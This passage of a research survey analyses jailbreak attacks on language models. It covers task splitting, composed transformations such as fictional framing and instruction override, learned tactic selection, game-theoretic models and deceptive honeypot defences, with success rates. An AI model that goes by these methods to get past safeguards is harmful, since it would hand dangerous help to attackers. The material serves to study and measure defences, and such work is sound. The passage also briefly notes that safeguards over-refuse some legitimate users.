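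Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split a task into requests that were each acceptable under Anthropic's policy. Four of those 10 led to a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal.

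Splitting a task in this way can make several layers fail together. The input filter, the model and the output filter can all assess each exchange correctly and still miss the purpose of the whole task, so another filter of the same kind would not help. Monitoring across conversations might help, but it doesn't cover what the attacker does with a different company's model.

Another tester, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers had both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker obtained useful information for only two questions, both from the second group. Fable 5.1's safeguards also inconvenienced some legitimate users. They caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

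Fable 5.1's own refusals were slightly weaker than Fable 5's. Without filters or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's public website, both models reached about 99.5%.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a similar combination. The model's cyber safeguards were about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic again found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Without the extra safeguards, however, the model refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tasks less often than the other models compared. Anthropic had temporarily widened the safety margin of its cyber filters while it worked to reduce false alarms.

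The filters now affect who can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

A strong layer can also hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. With the system-level biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Developers therefore need to test each layer with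 the others switched off, as well as the whole system.

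## 2026: measuring which pairs of transformations strengthen each other

An attack on a layered system needs components that work together, but until 2026 researchers knew little about which ones do. They had found the combined jailbreaks of 2023 and 2024 through intuition, random draws or searches that kept whatever worked. These jailbreaks showed that strong combinations exist, but not how common they are. In May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues measured this by testing every ordered pair of twelve transformations.

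### Twelve transformations in every order

The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. Bugnot and colleagues wanted models that refuse plain harmful requests but don't block every weak jailbreak, since a model that refuses everything would show no interactions between transformations. Each transformation is a language model with a fixed instruction for rewriting requests. In a pair, the second model rewrites the first one's output. The attacker gets no feedback from the target and can't change the order or try again.

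Automated judges scored the answers. The table gives the success rate of each transformation alone on the 520 requests.

| Transformation | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False premises | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Fallacious argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
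| Example dialogues | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Forced completion | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Instruction override | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inserted symbols | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

The fictional scenario accounts for much of each average. Without it, the averages are 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

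A pair had to pass two tests to count as synergistic. First, it had to produce enough complete prompts, meaning prompts that showed traces of both transformations. A separate classifier detected each transformation, and these classifiers averaged 91.67% accuracy on 266 prompts that the researchers had labelled by hand. Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts was below the median for that model, which was 134 out of 520 for DeepSeek. Second, the pair's success rate on complete prompts had to be higher than the success rate of its better component.

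Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, counting dropped pairs as failures. Among the half that were not dropped, the share was 10% to 28%. No pair improved on its components on all three models.

### Interference and order

Some transformations cancelled each other out before the prompt reached the target model. When symbols were inserted first, most pairs produced no complete prompts, probably because the next rewriter turned the garbled text back into ordinary words. Encryption followed by paraphrase also tended to lose one of the two changes. Transformations that add an argument or a false premise survived much more often. Prompts built with false premises kept both changes in about 420 of 520 cases on average.

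The attacker's tools cause this kind of interference as much as the target does. A language model that rewrites text may clean up its input, whereas the random string compositions of 2024 applied each step as an exact rule. An attacker who inserts the symbols with code would avoid much of the loss.

Other pairs kept both changes but still rarely succeeded. Bugnot and colleagues combined instruction override, a direct command to ignore earlier instructions, with inserted symbols, translation, encryption or paraphrase. These pairs averaged 338 complete prompts but a success rate of only 0.76%. According to the table, the better component of each pair had an average success rate of 5.1% across the three models, so adding the override seems to have removed most of the other component's effect. A model may recognise the override, which is a very familiar attack, and refuse whatever comes with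 it.

Order mattered most for the fictional scenario. When it was applied after a weaker transformation, the pair had a much higher success rate than the weaker transformation alone, but a lower one than the fictional scenario alone. In the reverse order, the pair's success rate was usually lower still. Comparing each pair only with its weaker component would therefore have made many pairs look synergistic when the gain came from one strong transformation. Bugnot and colleagues' table of pairs that begin with false premises could lead readers to make this mistake. It marks the fictional scenario as a gain on all three models, which agrees with their other results only if the comparison is with false premises alone.

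Three of the pairs that passed on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo end with example dialogues, in which the prompt shows the model complying with other harmful requests. These pairs begin with false premises, fallacious argument or translation. Measurements of model activations had suggested that an attack should gain most by hiding the harm and weakening refusal at the same time. Translation followed by example dialogues fits that prediction. The other two pairs don't fit it well, because both transformations in each pair seem to work mainly by weakening refusal. However, the study tests the prediction poorly, because the transformations that hide harm best were also most often lost in rewriting.

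### How reliable the synergies are

A pair's success rate covers only the requests for which both changes persisted, while each component's rate covers all 520. Suppose that a transformation succeeds on 40% of 130 mild requests and on none of the other 390, which gives it a rate of 10%. If a second transformation adds nothing and persists only on the mild requests, the pair's rate will be 40%, which looks like strong synergy. This could easily happen, because a rewriting model may refuse or soften the worst requests. Computing the components' rates on the same requests as the pair's rate would fix the problem.

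The samples are also small. A pair with 134 complete prompts and a 10% success rate has a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 134) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The component's rate, from 520 requests, has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a pair would have to beat its component by nearly 6 points to pass a conventional significance test. Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and any margin above zero counts as synergy. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, instruction override and inserted symbols each had a success rate of zero, so a single success would have been enough for that pair to beat both components. One error by the automated judges could have supplied it.

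This objection weakens the evidence for individual synergies more than it weakens the main finding. If every pair had the same true success rate as its better component, random error alone would make the pair score higher in 40% to 50% of cases, or 26 to 33 of the roughly 66 pairs that remained after filtering. Bugnot and colleagues found only 7 to 18 such pairs. Many pairs must therefore have a lower true success rate than their better component, so interference is common on these models even if some of the synergies are due to chance.

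It is harder to explain why no pair improved on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues attribute this to differences in how developers trained the models, but chance could also explain it. If between 5% and 14% of pairs had improved on each model at random, the expected number that improved on all three would also have been well below one. Repeating the measurement on the same model with new requests would show which synergies are real.

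All three models were old by 2026, and the attacker was deliberately simple. Bugnot and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the threat, since a real attacker could choose the order, add steps or learn from refusals. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) provides a partial check on newer models by testing a jailbreak planted in the instruction files that AI agents load. Its success rate ranged from 13.7% on GLM-5.3-Flash to 68.9% on a Gemma 4 model. Adding obfuscation did not consistently strengthen the attack across seven models, and it weakened the attack on several. With a phonetic disguise, average success fell while the gap between the most and least vulnerable models grew from 55 to 69 percentage points. Interference therefore also occurs in newer models, and its size still depends heavily on the target.

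The best attack also differs between recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the same near-zero success rates for fixed transformations as Franco's measurements and adds results for Fable 5.1. Persuasive rewording without feedback succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the rate for a full search that revises its prompts. The same rewording succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5. A ranking of pairs from one model may therefore be out of date by the next release.

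### Compound jailbreaks of gpt-oss-20b

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) seems to contradict the finding that synergy is rare. Its attack on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, combined a contrast between good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own output. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% for the contrast alone to 71.4% for the full combination.

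| Elements | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-assessment | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The test used 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the success rates are fractions of categories, not requests. Shida and colleagues don't state how many of the ten requests had to succeed for a category to count. With only seven categories, the rates are very imprecise. A 95% Wilson interval, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) prefers to the usual approximation for rates near 0 or 1, runs from 3% to 51% for one success in seven and from 36% to 92% for five. Even if the full combination also succeeded in the one category where the contrast alone did, a test comparing the two attacks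 category by category would give a p-value of 0.125.

A bigger problem is that only the contrast was tested alone. Both of the most successful combinations include self-assessment, so if self-assessment alone had succeeded in five categories, neither combination would show synergy. Adding the persona to the contrast and self-assessment did not increase success, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that success increases with the number of elements.

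Shida and colleagues attribute their result to overload, suggesting that several demanding instructions use up the reasoning the model would otherwise spend on safety. They did not test this against other explanations. Requiring a particular form of answer also leaves less room for a refusal, which was how prefix injection and refusal suppression worked in 2023. Replacing the self-assessment with an equally demanding but unrelated task would help distinguish the two explanations. If overload is the cause, the unrelated task should work just as well.

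Attacks by people show a similarly uncertain hint of synergy. In the human red-teaming dialogues that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, a well-known type of prompt that combines fictional framing with conflicting goals succeeded in 7 of 22 cases (31.8%). The broader families that its components belong to succeeded in 15.1% and 11.9% of dialogues. But the Wilson interval for 7 of 22 runs from 16% to 53%, and people may have chosen the combination because they already knew it worked.

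### Optimus and the scoring of prompts

A much larger collection of combined jailbreaks also leaves the question of synergy open, because its main score rates prompts instead of answers. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 sets of tactics from existing jailbreaks and applied each set to 125 harmful requests, which produced 114,000 prompts. They then rated the prompts with a score called Optimus. It depends on S, the similarity in meaning between the original request and the rewritten prompt, and H, the probability that a classifier assigns to the rewritten prompt being unsafe:

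J = [ 2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H) ] × P_S × P_H

The fraction is high when a prompt keeps the original meaning but looks harmless. P_S lowers the score for prompts that nearly copy the request, and P_H lowers it for prompts that look so harmless they have probably lost the intent. The score peaks at about S = 0.57 and H = 0.43.

Hossain and colleagues argue that the score predicts how well attacks work, even though the formula does not depend on what the target model does. They compared average scores with attack success in 13 categories of cyberattack, but success was between 97.4% and 100% in every category, so there was almost no variation to predict. For example, prompts about exploit kits scored 0.334 and prompts about backdoors scored 0.232, but both had a 100% success rate.

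Those high rates also come from a weak definition of success, which counts any answer that isn't a refusal. Hossain and colleagues trained three models to generate new combined prompts, and 84% to 98% of these prompts succeeded by that definition. The average StrongREJECT score, which measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1, was only 0.21 or 0.22. A separate harm classifier flagged 40% to 46% of the answers. The figures for two of the three generators are identical in every row of the results, which suggests a copying error.

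The collection can't show whether tactics strengthen each other, because Hossain and colleagues did not compare sets of tactics with the individual tactics in them. Since every set is applied to the same 125 requests, a researcher could make this comparison by finding sets that differ by one tactic, sending both versions of each request to a model and judging the answers. The existing results are more informative about filters. A small prompt-screening classifier labelled the combined versions harmless more often, though it still flagged most of those about malware and data theft.

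### Learning which combinations to try

If synergies are rare and differ between models, an attacker needs an efficient way to find them. WildTeaming, by Jiang and colleagues, draws random combinations from a library of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics, so one request and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same library but trained a small neural network to choose the combinations.

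In each trial, the system generates 500 random combinations. For each one, the network estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, which together define a bell curve. The system draws a random value from each curve and picks the combination with the highest value. This method is called Thompson sampling. Combinations with uncertain estimates sometimes get high values, so the system keeps exploring. An attacking model then writes a prompt using the chosen combination, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the network updates its estimates. A single setting controls how much the system explores.

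The table gives success rates over 10,000 trials with the setting that explores least.

| Target | Random, one tactic | Random, three tactics | Learned, one tactic | Learned, three tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 25.0% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 17.7% | 55.8% | 37.1% |

Three random tactics worked no better than one. With 10,000 trials in each condition, the experiment would probably have detected an average gain of two points, so this result is much more precise than those for individual pairs. It agrees with Huang's finding that random string compositions were on average about as effective as single encodings. Even when a network learned which tactics to select, three succeeded less often than one. The tactics may have interfered with each other, or the network may have needed more trials to learn the larger space.

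Learning increased the success rate with one tactic more than twofold, but not necessarily by finding better attacks. The system chose both the request and the tactic, so it could succeed more often by choosing requests the model was less trained to refuse. Its successful requests against Mistral were more alike than WildTeaming's (average similarity 0.24 versus 0.17), while its tactics were almost as varied. Zymet and colleagues conclude that the models have stronger safeguards against certain kinds of request than against certain tactics. Testing the tactics on a fixed set of requests would isolate their contribution.

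Their second test used a fixed set of 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, so the system could choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts at each request, it succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral 7B and 93.4% of those to Llama 3 70B. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the network had already trained for 10,000 trials and that the figures for competing methods came from earlier publications. The test also lacks a comparison with random tactics over the same 150 attempts. If all requests were equally difficult, a 1.8% chance of success per attempt would be enough for the 93.4% result.

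The network's training carried over between models, even though the synergistic pairs did not. After training on Mistral, the network succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random selection and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 70B. The network may have learned which requests models tend to answer, and that could be similar across models even if the interactions between tactics are not.

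### An evaluation procedure

Each of these studies lacks a control that another one includes. A single evaluation could combine them at a manageable cost. Suppose a researcher has twelve transformations and 500 harmful requests. Each request goes to the model 48 times:

| Version of the request | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Plain, sent repeatedly | 12 |
| Each single transformation, once | 12 |
| Ordered pairs, drawn at random | 12 |
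| Ordered triples, drawn at random | 12 |

Adding 500 harmless requests in the same forms brings the total to 48,000 prompts, fewer than the 68,640 composed prompts that Bugnot and colleagues sent to each model. The single transformations give both the individual and union success rates. Because every row has the same number of attempts, the researcher can also compare their union directly with twelve random pairs, twelve random triples and twelve plain repetitions.

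*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts affects measured success rates. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 responses each, while a nested fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one response each. When both were limited to five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one. Repeating unmodified requests was also a strong baseline. Llama 2 7B gave at least one apparently useful harmful answer to 50% of them within 100 attempts, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

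A researcher can report success for every smaller number of attempts without running new tests. If c of the n attempts at a request succeed, the chance that a random selection of K attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Averaging this over requests gives a curve that shows whether composition makes each attempt stronger or only supplies more distinct attempts. Even equal numbers of attempts may conceal unequal costs, because some attacks call other models to rewrite and score their prompts.

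The random draw tests each of the 132 pairs on only about 45 requests. That is enough to estimate the average effect of composition or to compare groups of pairs, such as those that combine an encoding with a role-play and those that combine two role-plays, but too few to identify individual synergies. To identify those, the researcher can test the ten most promising pairs and their components on 500 new requests. The requests should be new because the best of 132 noisy results will look better than it is. The researcher should report results on all 500 requests, which show what an attacker would achieve, and on the subset where both changes persisted, with the components' rates computed on the same subset.

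The judge has to check whether an answer is useful. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks by searching answers for refusal phrases and by applying StrongREJECT's instructions, which combine three ratings:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Translation into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by the search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when scored by StrongREJECT's instructions with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers checked one set of 50 answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Composed prompts are especially likely to produce such answers, and answer quality may also fall as an attacker adds steps.

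A judge that makes more errors on one attack than on another can create a synergy where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a single transformation and a pair both truly succeed on 5% of requests, and the judge detects 90% of the successes. If it wrongly flags 5% of failed answers to the single transformation but 10% of the more garbled answers to the pair, the measured rates are 9.3% and 14%. People should therefore check a sample of answers separately for singles, pairs and triples.

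The harmless requests measure over-refusal and also help explain interference. If the model can't answer a harmless request disguised by two transformations, its failure to answer a harmful one disguised the same way is probably due to confusion. If it answers the harmless request but refuses the harmful one, the safety training has worked on that combination.

An evaluation of a defence should report results separately for the transformations and combinations that the developer held out of training. Maple and colleagues keep their benchmark's attacks secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them.

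McNemar's test is the natural choice for comparing two attacks on the same requests. It ignores requests where both attacks succeed or both fail and checks whether the rest divide evenly between the two. Suppose a pair succeeds on 18 requests where its better component fails, and fails on 6 where that component succeeds. The p-value is 0.023, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But among 132 comparisons with no real difference, about 6 or 7 would pass that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.00038 for all 132 pairs or 0.005 for the ten in the second stage, and this pair would fail both. To count as synergistic, a pair should pass the corrected test against each of its components.

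*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) follows this procedure for ten models, using McNemar's test and a significance threshold of 0.0011 for 45 comparisons. Many jailbreak studies don't, such as Niloy and Rahaman's, which found significant differences between the models in 14 of 21 pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons. They justify this by calling the study exploratory.

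The last stage should compare an adaptive method, such as the one by Zymet and colleagues, with random selection, using the same requests and the same number of attempts. The results should also report how many trials any search before the test used, because an attack that works on the first attempt may have taken 10,000 trials to find.

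## 2026: what the theory says about composed jailbreaks

Measurements show how often composed jailbreaks succeed against particular models, but not whether a better defence could stop them all. The 2019 theorems resolved that question for image classifiers in one simple setting. Their proofs depend on assumptions that mostly don't hold for text, so a theory of jailbreaks needs different assumptions.

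### Which assumptions carry over

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, explains why vision researchers allow an attacker only small changes to an image's pixels. The correct label depends on the image, so if an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. Limiting pixel changes rules out such replacements. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so there is no similar reason to limit how much a jailbreak changes the request. The attacker can rewrite all of it, add pages of text or spread it over a conversation.

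The attacker benefits from having no budget but still needs a usable answer, which helps the defender. The attacks in Theorem 1 make inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable. A useful jailbreak cannot obscure its request in this way, because the target model has to recover the intent to answer it. A defence that can interpret the prompt as well as the target can therefore has the information it needs. The proof of Theorem 1 does not apply, then, to a request that is harmful in itself and merely disguised.

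A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, single or composed, so a theorem can prove that some attacks must succeed only if it assumes a limit on over-refusal.

### An illustration with two filters

This example uses invented numbers to show how the trade-off changes form. One filter blocks text that does not read like ordinary language. The other blocks requests with a harmful meaning but cannot decode anything.

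| Defence | Encoded attacks blocked | Fluent rewordings blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| Filter for meaning | 5% | 90% | 3% |
| Both, blocking if either objects | 90.5% | 90.5% | 3% to 6% |

The figures for blocked attacks in the last row assume that the filters make independent errors. Each filter misses most of what the other catches, like the strong and weak features in the vision theorems. The system can block a request whenever either filter flags it, which keeps almost all the protection of both. An image system, by contrast, has to choose between its two classifiers when they disagree. Blocking on either flag also stops more harmless requests, especially those with unusual text. If the first filter judges only by form, it will block about 90% of harmless encoded text, such as a programmer's data file.

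Composition can defeat both the filter for unnatural text and the filter for meaning. A code whose output reads like ordinary sentences would get past the first because the output is fluent and past the second because the content is hidden.

Real filters can have a much worse trade-off than this. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests five guard models against encoded jailbreaks of systems that accept images. For four of the five, the only threshold that kept over-refusal within 35% blocked nothing. A decoding model ten times larger did not solve the problem. With one guard, it reduced the success rate of image attacks from 25% to 5%, but text attacks succeeded more often, and there was no significant change overall. Over-refusal also rose, from 84% to 88% with one guard and from 87% to 90% with another.

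### A game with a limited budget

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses composed jailbreaks as a game between an attacker and a defender. (ICML lists the paper as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*.) The attacker starts with a harmful intent i, which occurs with probability p(i), and hides it using a set s of k skills (called transformations in earlier sections), such as metaphor or role-play. The order of the skills doesn't matter in the game, so ten skills form 10 sets of one, 45 pairs and 120 triples.

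The defender spends an effort r(i, s) on each combination of intent and skill set. All these efforts together cannot exceed a budget c. Effort on one skill set may also protect against another, and the transfer matrix T records how much. The chance of blocking an attack with intent i and skill set s is

a(i, s) = min{ 1, sum over t of T(t→s) × r(i, t) }

where T(t→s) is the protection against s gained from each unit of effort on t. The attacker gains 1 if the attack gets through and 0 if it does not.

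For each intent, the attacker uses the skill set with the weakest protection. This is the union attacker again, choosing among skill sets instead of single attack types. Wu and colleagues prove that this attacker does at least as well as one who uses the same skill for every intent, or one who searches for skills using feedback from the target. The value of the game is the attacker's average success when both sides play as well as they can:

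value = 1 − max over r of [ sum over i of p(i) × min over s of a(i, s) ]

Without transfer, T is the identity matrix and a(i, s) is just r(i, s). Let N be the number of skill sets. The attacker looks for the least protected one, so the defender gains nothing by protecting some sets better than others and should spread the effort for each intent evenly. If a fraction q(i) of the budget goes to intent i, every skill set for that intent is blocked with probability q(i) × c / N. The average chance of blocking is then

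(c / N) × sum over i of p(i) × q(i)

which is largest when the whole budget goes to the most likely intent. The value is therefore

1 − (c / N) × (largest p(i))

provided that c is no larger than N. With one intent, ten skills and a budget of 5, the attacker succeeds half the time with single skills, 89% of the time with pairs and 96% of the time with triples. The number of skill sets grows much faster than any realistic budget, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a defender who relies only on a larger budget will eventually fail.

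### How transfer changes the result

The opposite extreme is full transfer, where every unit of effort protects equally against all skill sets. A budget of 1 then blocks every attack for one intent, and the value is 0 however many skills the attacker combines. Real defences lie between these extremes. The table adds a case where each unit of effort spent on one skill set protects a tenth as much against every other.

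| Skills combined | Skill sets | No transfer | 10% transfer | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0 |

With 10% transfer, the attacker's success never rises above 0.50, however many skill sets there are. With 20% transfer, the attacker's success is zero in every row. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if transfer is close to zero for most combinations. In the training results of 2024 to 2026, strengthening refusal protected against several disguises at once but did little against code obfuscation.

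Composition could even help the defender. Suppose that effort on a single transformation also protects against every pair that contains it. Spreading the budget of 5 over ten transformations blocks each of them half the time. The defence might recognise either component of a pair, and under the game's additive rule their protections add up to 1, so pairs never succeed. In the 2026 measurements, models rarely answered pairs that included a familiar instruction override, which looks like an example of this effect.

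Wu and colleagues also analyse a more realistic game in which transfer is limited. Their condition limits only the total protection each skill set can receive from all sources, so it does not rule out a single defence that protects against everything, as they intend it to. Refusing every request, for example, would protect fully against every skill set without violating the condition. This is the easiest defence to build, yet the game without transfer requires a separate unit of effort for each skill set. The budget is meant to include the loss of usefulness as well as training and computing costs, but the attacker's and defender's payoffs do not count refusals of harmless requests. Nobody has measured c for a real system, and the value of 5 is only an example.

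The game also leaves out transfer between intents. If one harmful intent is slightly more common than the others, the best strategy without transfer is to spend the whole budget on it and leave the rest unprotected. Real developers have better options, because a model that learns to recognize role-play attacks on one subject may also recognize them on others.

### The test on GPT-3.5

To test the attack, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests using skills such as poetry, metaphor and technical jargon. They tried five prompts for each combination of request and skill, chose the skill that the target model refused least often, and then sent 20 more prompts using that skill. An answer counted as a success if it got past a filter and a rating model judged it at least slightly helpful for the original goal.

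| Attacker's choice | Prompts not refused by GPT-3.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 single skills | 58% | 0.20 |
| 5 single skills | 65% | 0.31 |
| 10 single skills | 78% | 0.45 |
| Pairs of skills | 80% | 0.50 |

The score rose with the number of options, as the game predicts, but much more slowly than it would without transfer. For a single intent, a value of 0.20 with two skills corresponds to a budget of 1.6. With that budget, the formula gives 0.68 for five skills, 0.84 for ten and 0.96 for 45 pairs. Considerable transfer could explain the difference, and so could unhelpful answers, which lower the score but count as successes in the basic game.

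The 0.05 gain from single skills to pairs is weak evidence that composition strengthens attacks. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so the attacker probably had more options to try as well as more skills in each prompt. With 100 requests, the standard error of each score could be as large as the gain. Answers counted as successes had an average helpfulness of about 2.6 out of 5 for single skills and 2.5 for pairs, so most of them gave only partial help.

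The attack scored 0.52 on GPT-4, where the best of four existing attacks scored 0.31. It scored 0.48 on the newer GPT-4.1. Wu and colleagues also simulated the game with 30 skill sets and six intents, and the attacker's success settled at the predicted value. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the theorem, so it tests the mathematics but not whether real defences behave this way.

### Misleading the attacker

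Wu and colleagues propose a defence that gives attackers false information. The defender pretends to be weak against a particular skill set, for example by accepting such requests and giving harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker then concentrates on the false weak point, and the defender can concentrate the budget there too. If c is a whole number, the value of the game becomes

1 − (sum of the c largest intent probabilities)

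The number of skill sets no longer matters. The value is the same as under full transfer, because in both cases one unit of effort fully protects against an intent. With one intent and a budget of 5, the attacker never succeeds. But with the same budget and 100 equally likely intents, the value for an attacker with ten single skills falls only from 0.995 to 0.95.

Both the proof that this defence is optimal and the experiment assume that the attacker believes the false signal. Wu and colleagues forced their attacker to use the combinations that the target already resisted best, rather than building a deceptive system. This reduced the attack's score by 71% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4, where the misdirected attacker would still score about 0.31. The reductions therefore measure how much an attacker would lose if the deception worked perfectly, not how often it would work.

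*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that deceives attackers. When the protected model refuses a request, a second model writes a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. A third model checks whether the reply is convincing and sends it back for revision if it is not. An automated attacker that accepts the reply stops searching. On one set of requests, the system reduced the success rate of a multi-turn attack on GPT-OSS-20B from 100% to 9%. On another set, the success rate for Llama 3 8B fell only from 79% to 69%. The attackers and the defence both used GPT-4.1-mini to evaluate replies, which probably made the attackers easier to fool. For GPT-4.1-mini itself, adding the deception to an output filter reduced the success rate from 8–26% to 2% or less.

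Other systems try to keep the attacker occupied. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a bait model that gives vague, unusable answers and asks follow-up questions. One agent in *HoneyTrap* (2026) has instructions to make attackers think they are about to succeed.

Deception has drawbacks that the game leaves out. Zhao and colleagues use deception only after the model refuses a request, which protects users whose requests it answers. But a harmless user whom the model wrongly refuses gets a misleading reply instead of a clear refusal, and may not realise it. Outside testers could report false jailbreaks and miss real ones. An attacker who reads the answers carefully or tries to use them can also discover the deception and go back to searching.

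### Loss of answer quality with depth

The basic game gives the attacker full credit for any answer that gets through. In the more realistic version, the answer becomes less useful as the attacker combines more skills, and the attacker's expected gain is

u₀(i) × g(k) × (1 − a(i, s))

where u₀(i) is the value of a direct answer and g(k) the fraction of it that survives k skills. Wu and colleagues assume that g never rises and eventually approaches zero, so some finite number of skills is best for the attacker.

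If each skill removes 20% of the answer's value, the expected gain in the example without transfer is 0.40 with one skill, 0.57 with two and 0.49 with three, so the attacker should stop at two. If each skill removes only 5%, the expected gains with one to four skills are 0.48, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80, so the best number is three. An attacker can therefore benefit from combining more skills when the model understands disguised requests better.

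Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss for eight attacks. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so they instructed or trained models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers. The tax is the share of normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

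Without an attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.9% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt reduced this to about 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. Filling the prompt with example dialogues barely reduced accuracy. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so an attack's success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

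Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was similar for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Zhu and colleagues later found that it fell sharply as Claude models became more capable. Differences between the attacks may explain the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues told the models that rewrote questions to keep them intact, but rewriting may still change or lose information that no target model can recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, from which a better model can recover more. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result.

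Their results give some support to the idea that depth reduces quality. The number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt, a rough measure of its complexity, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss of accuracy. The relationship held separately for ciphers and for other jailbreaks. The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. It was 21.8% on a set of hard science questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40%.

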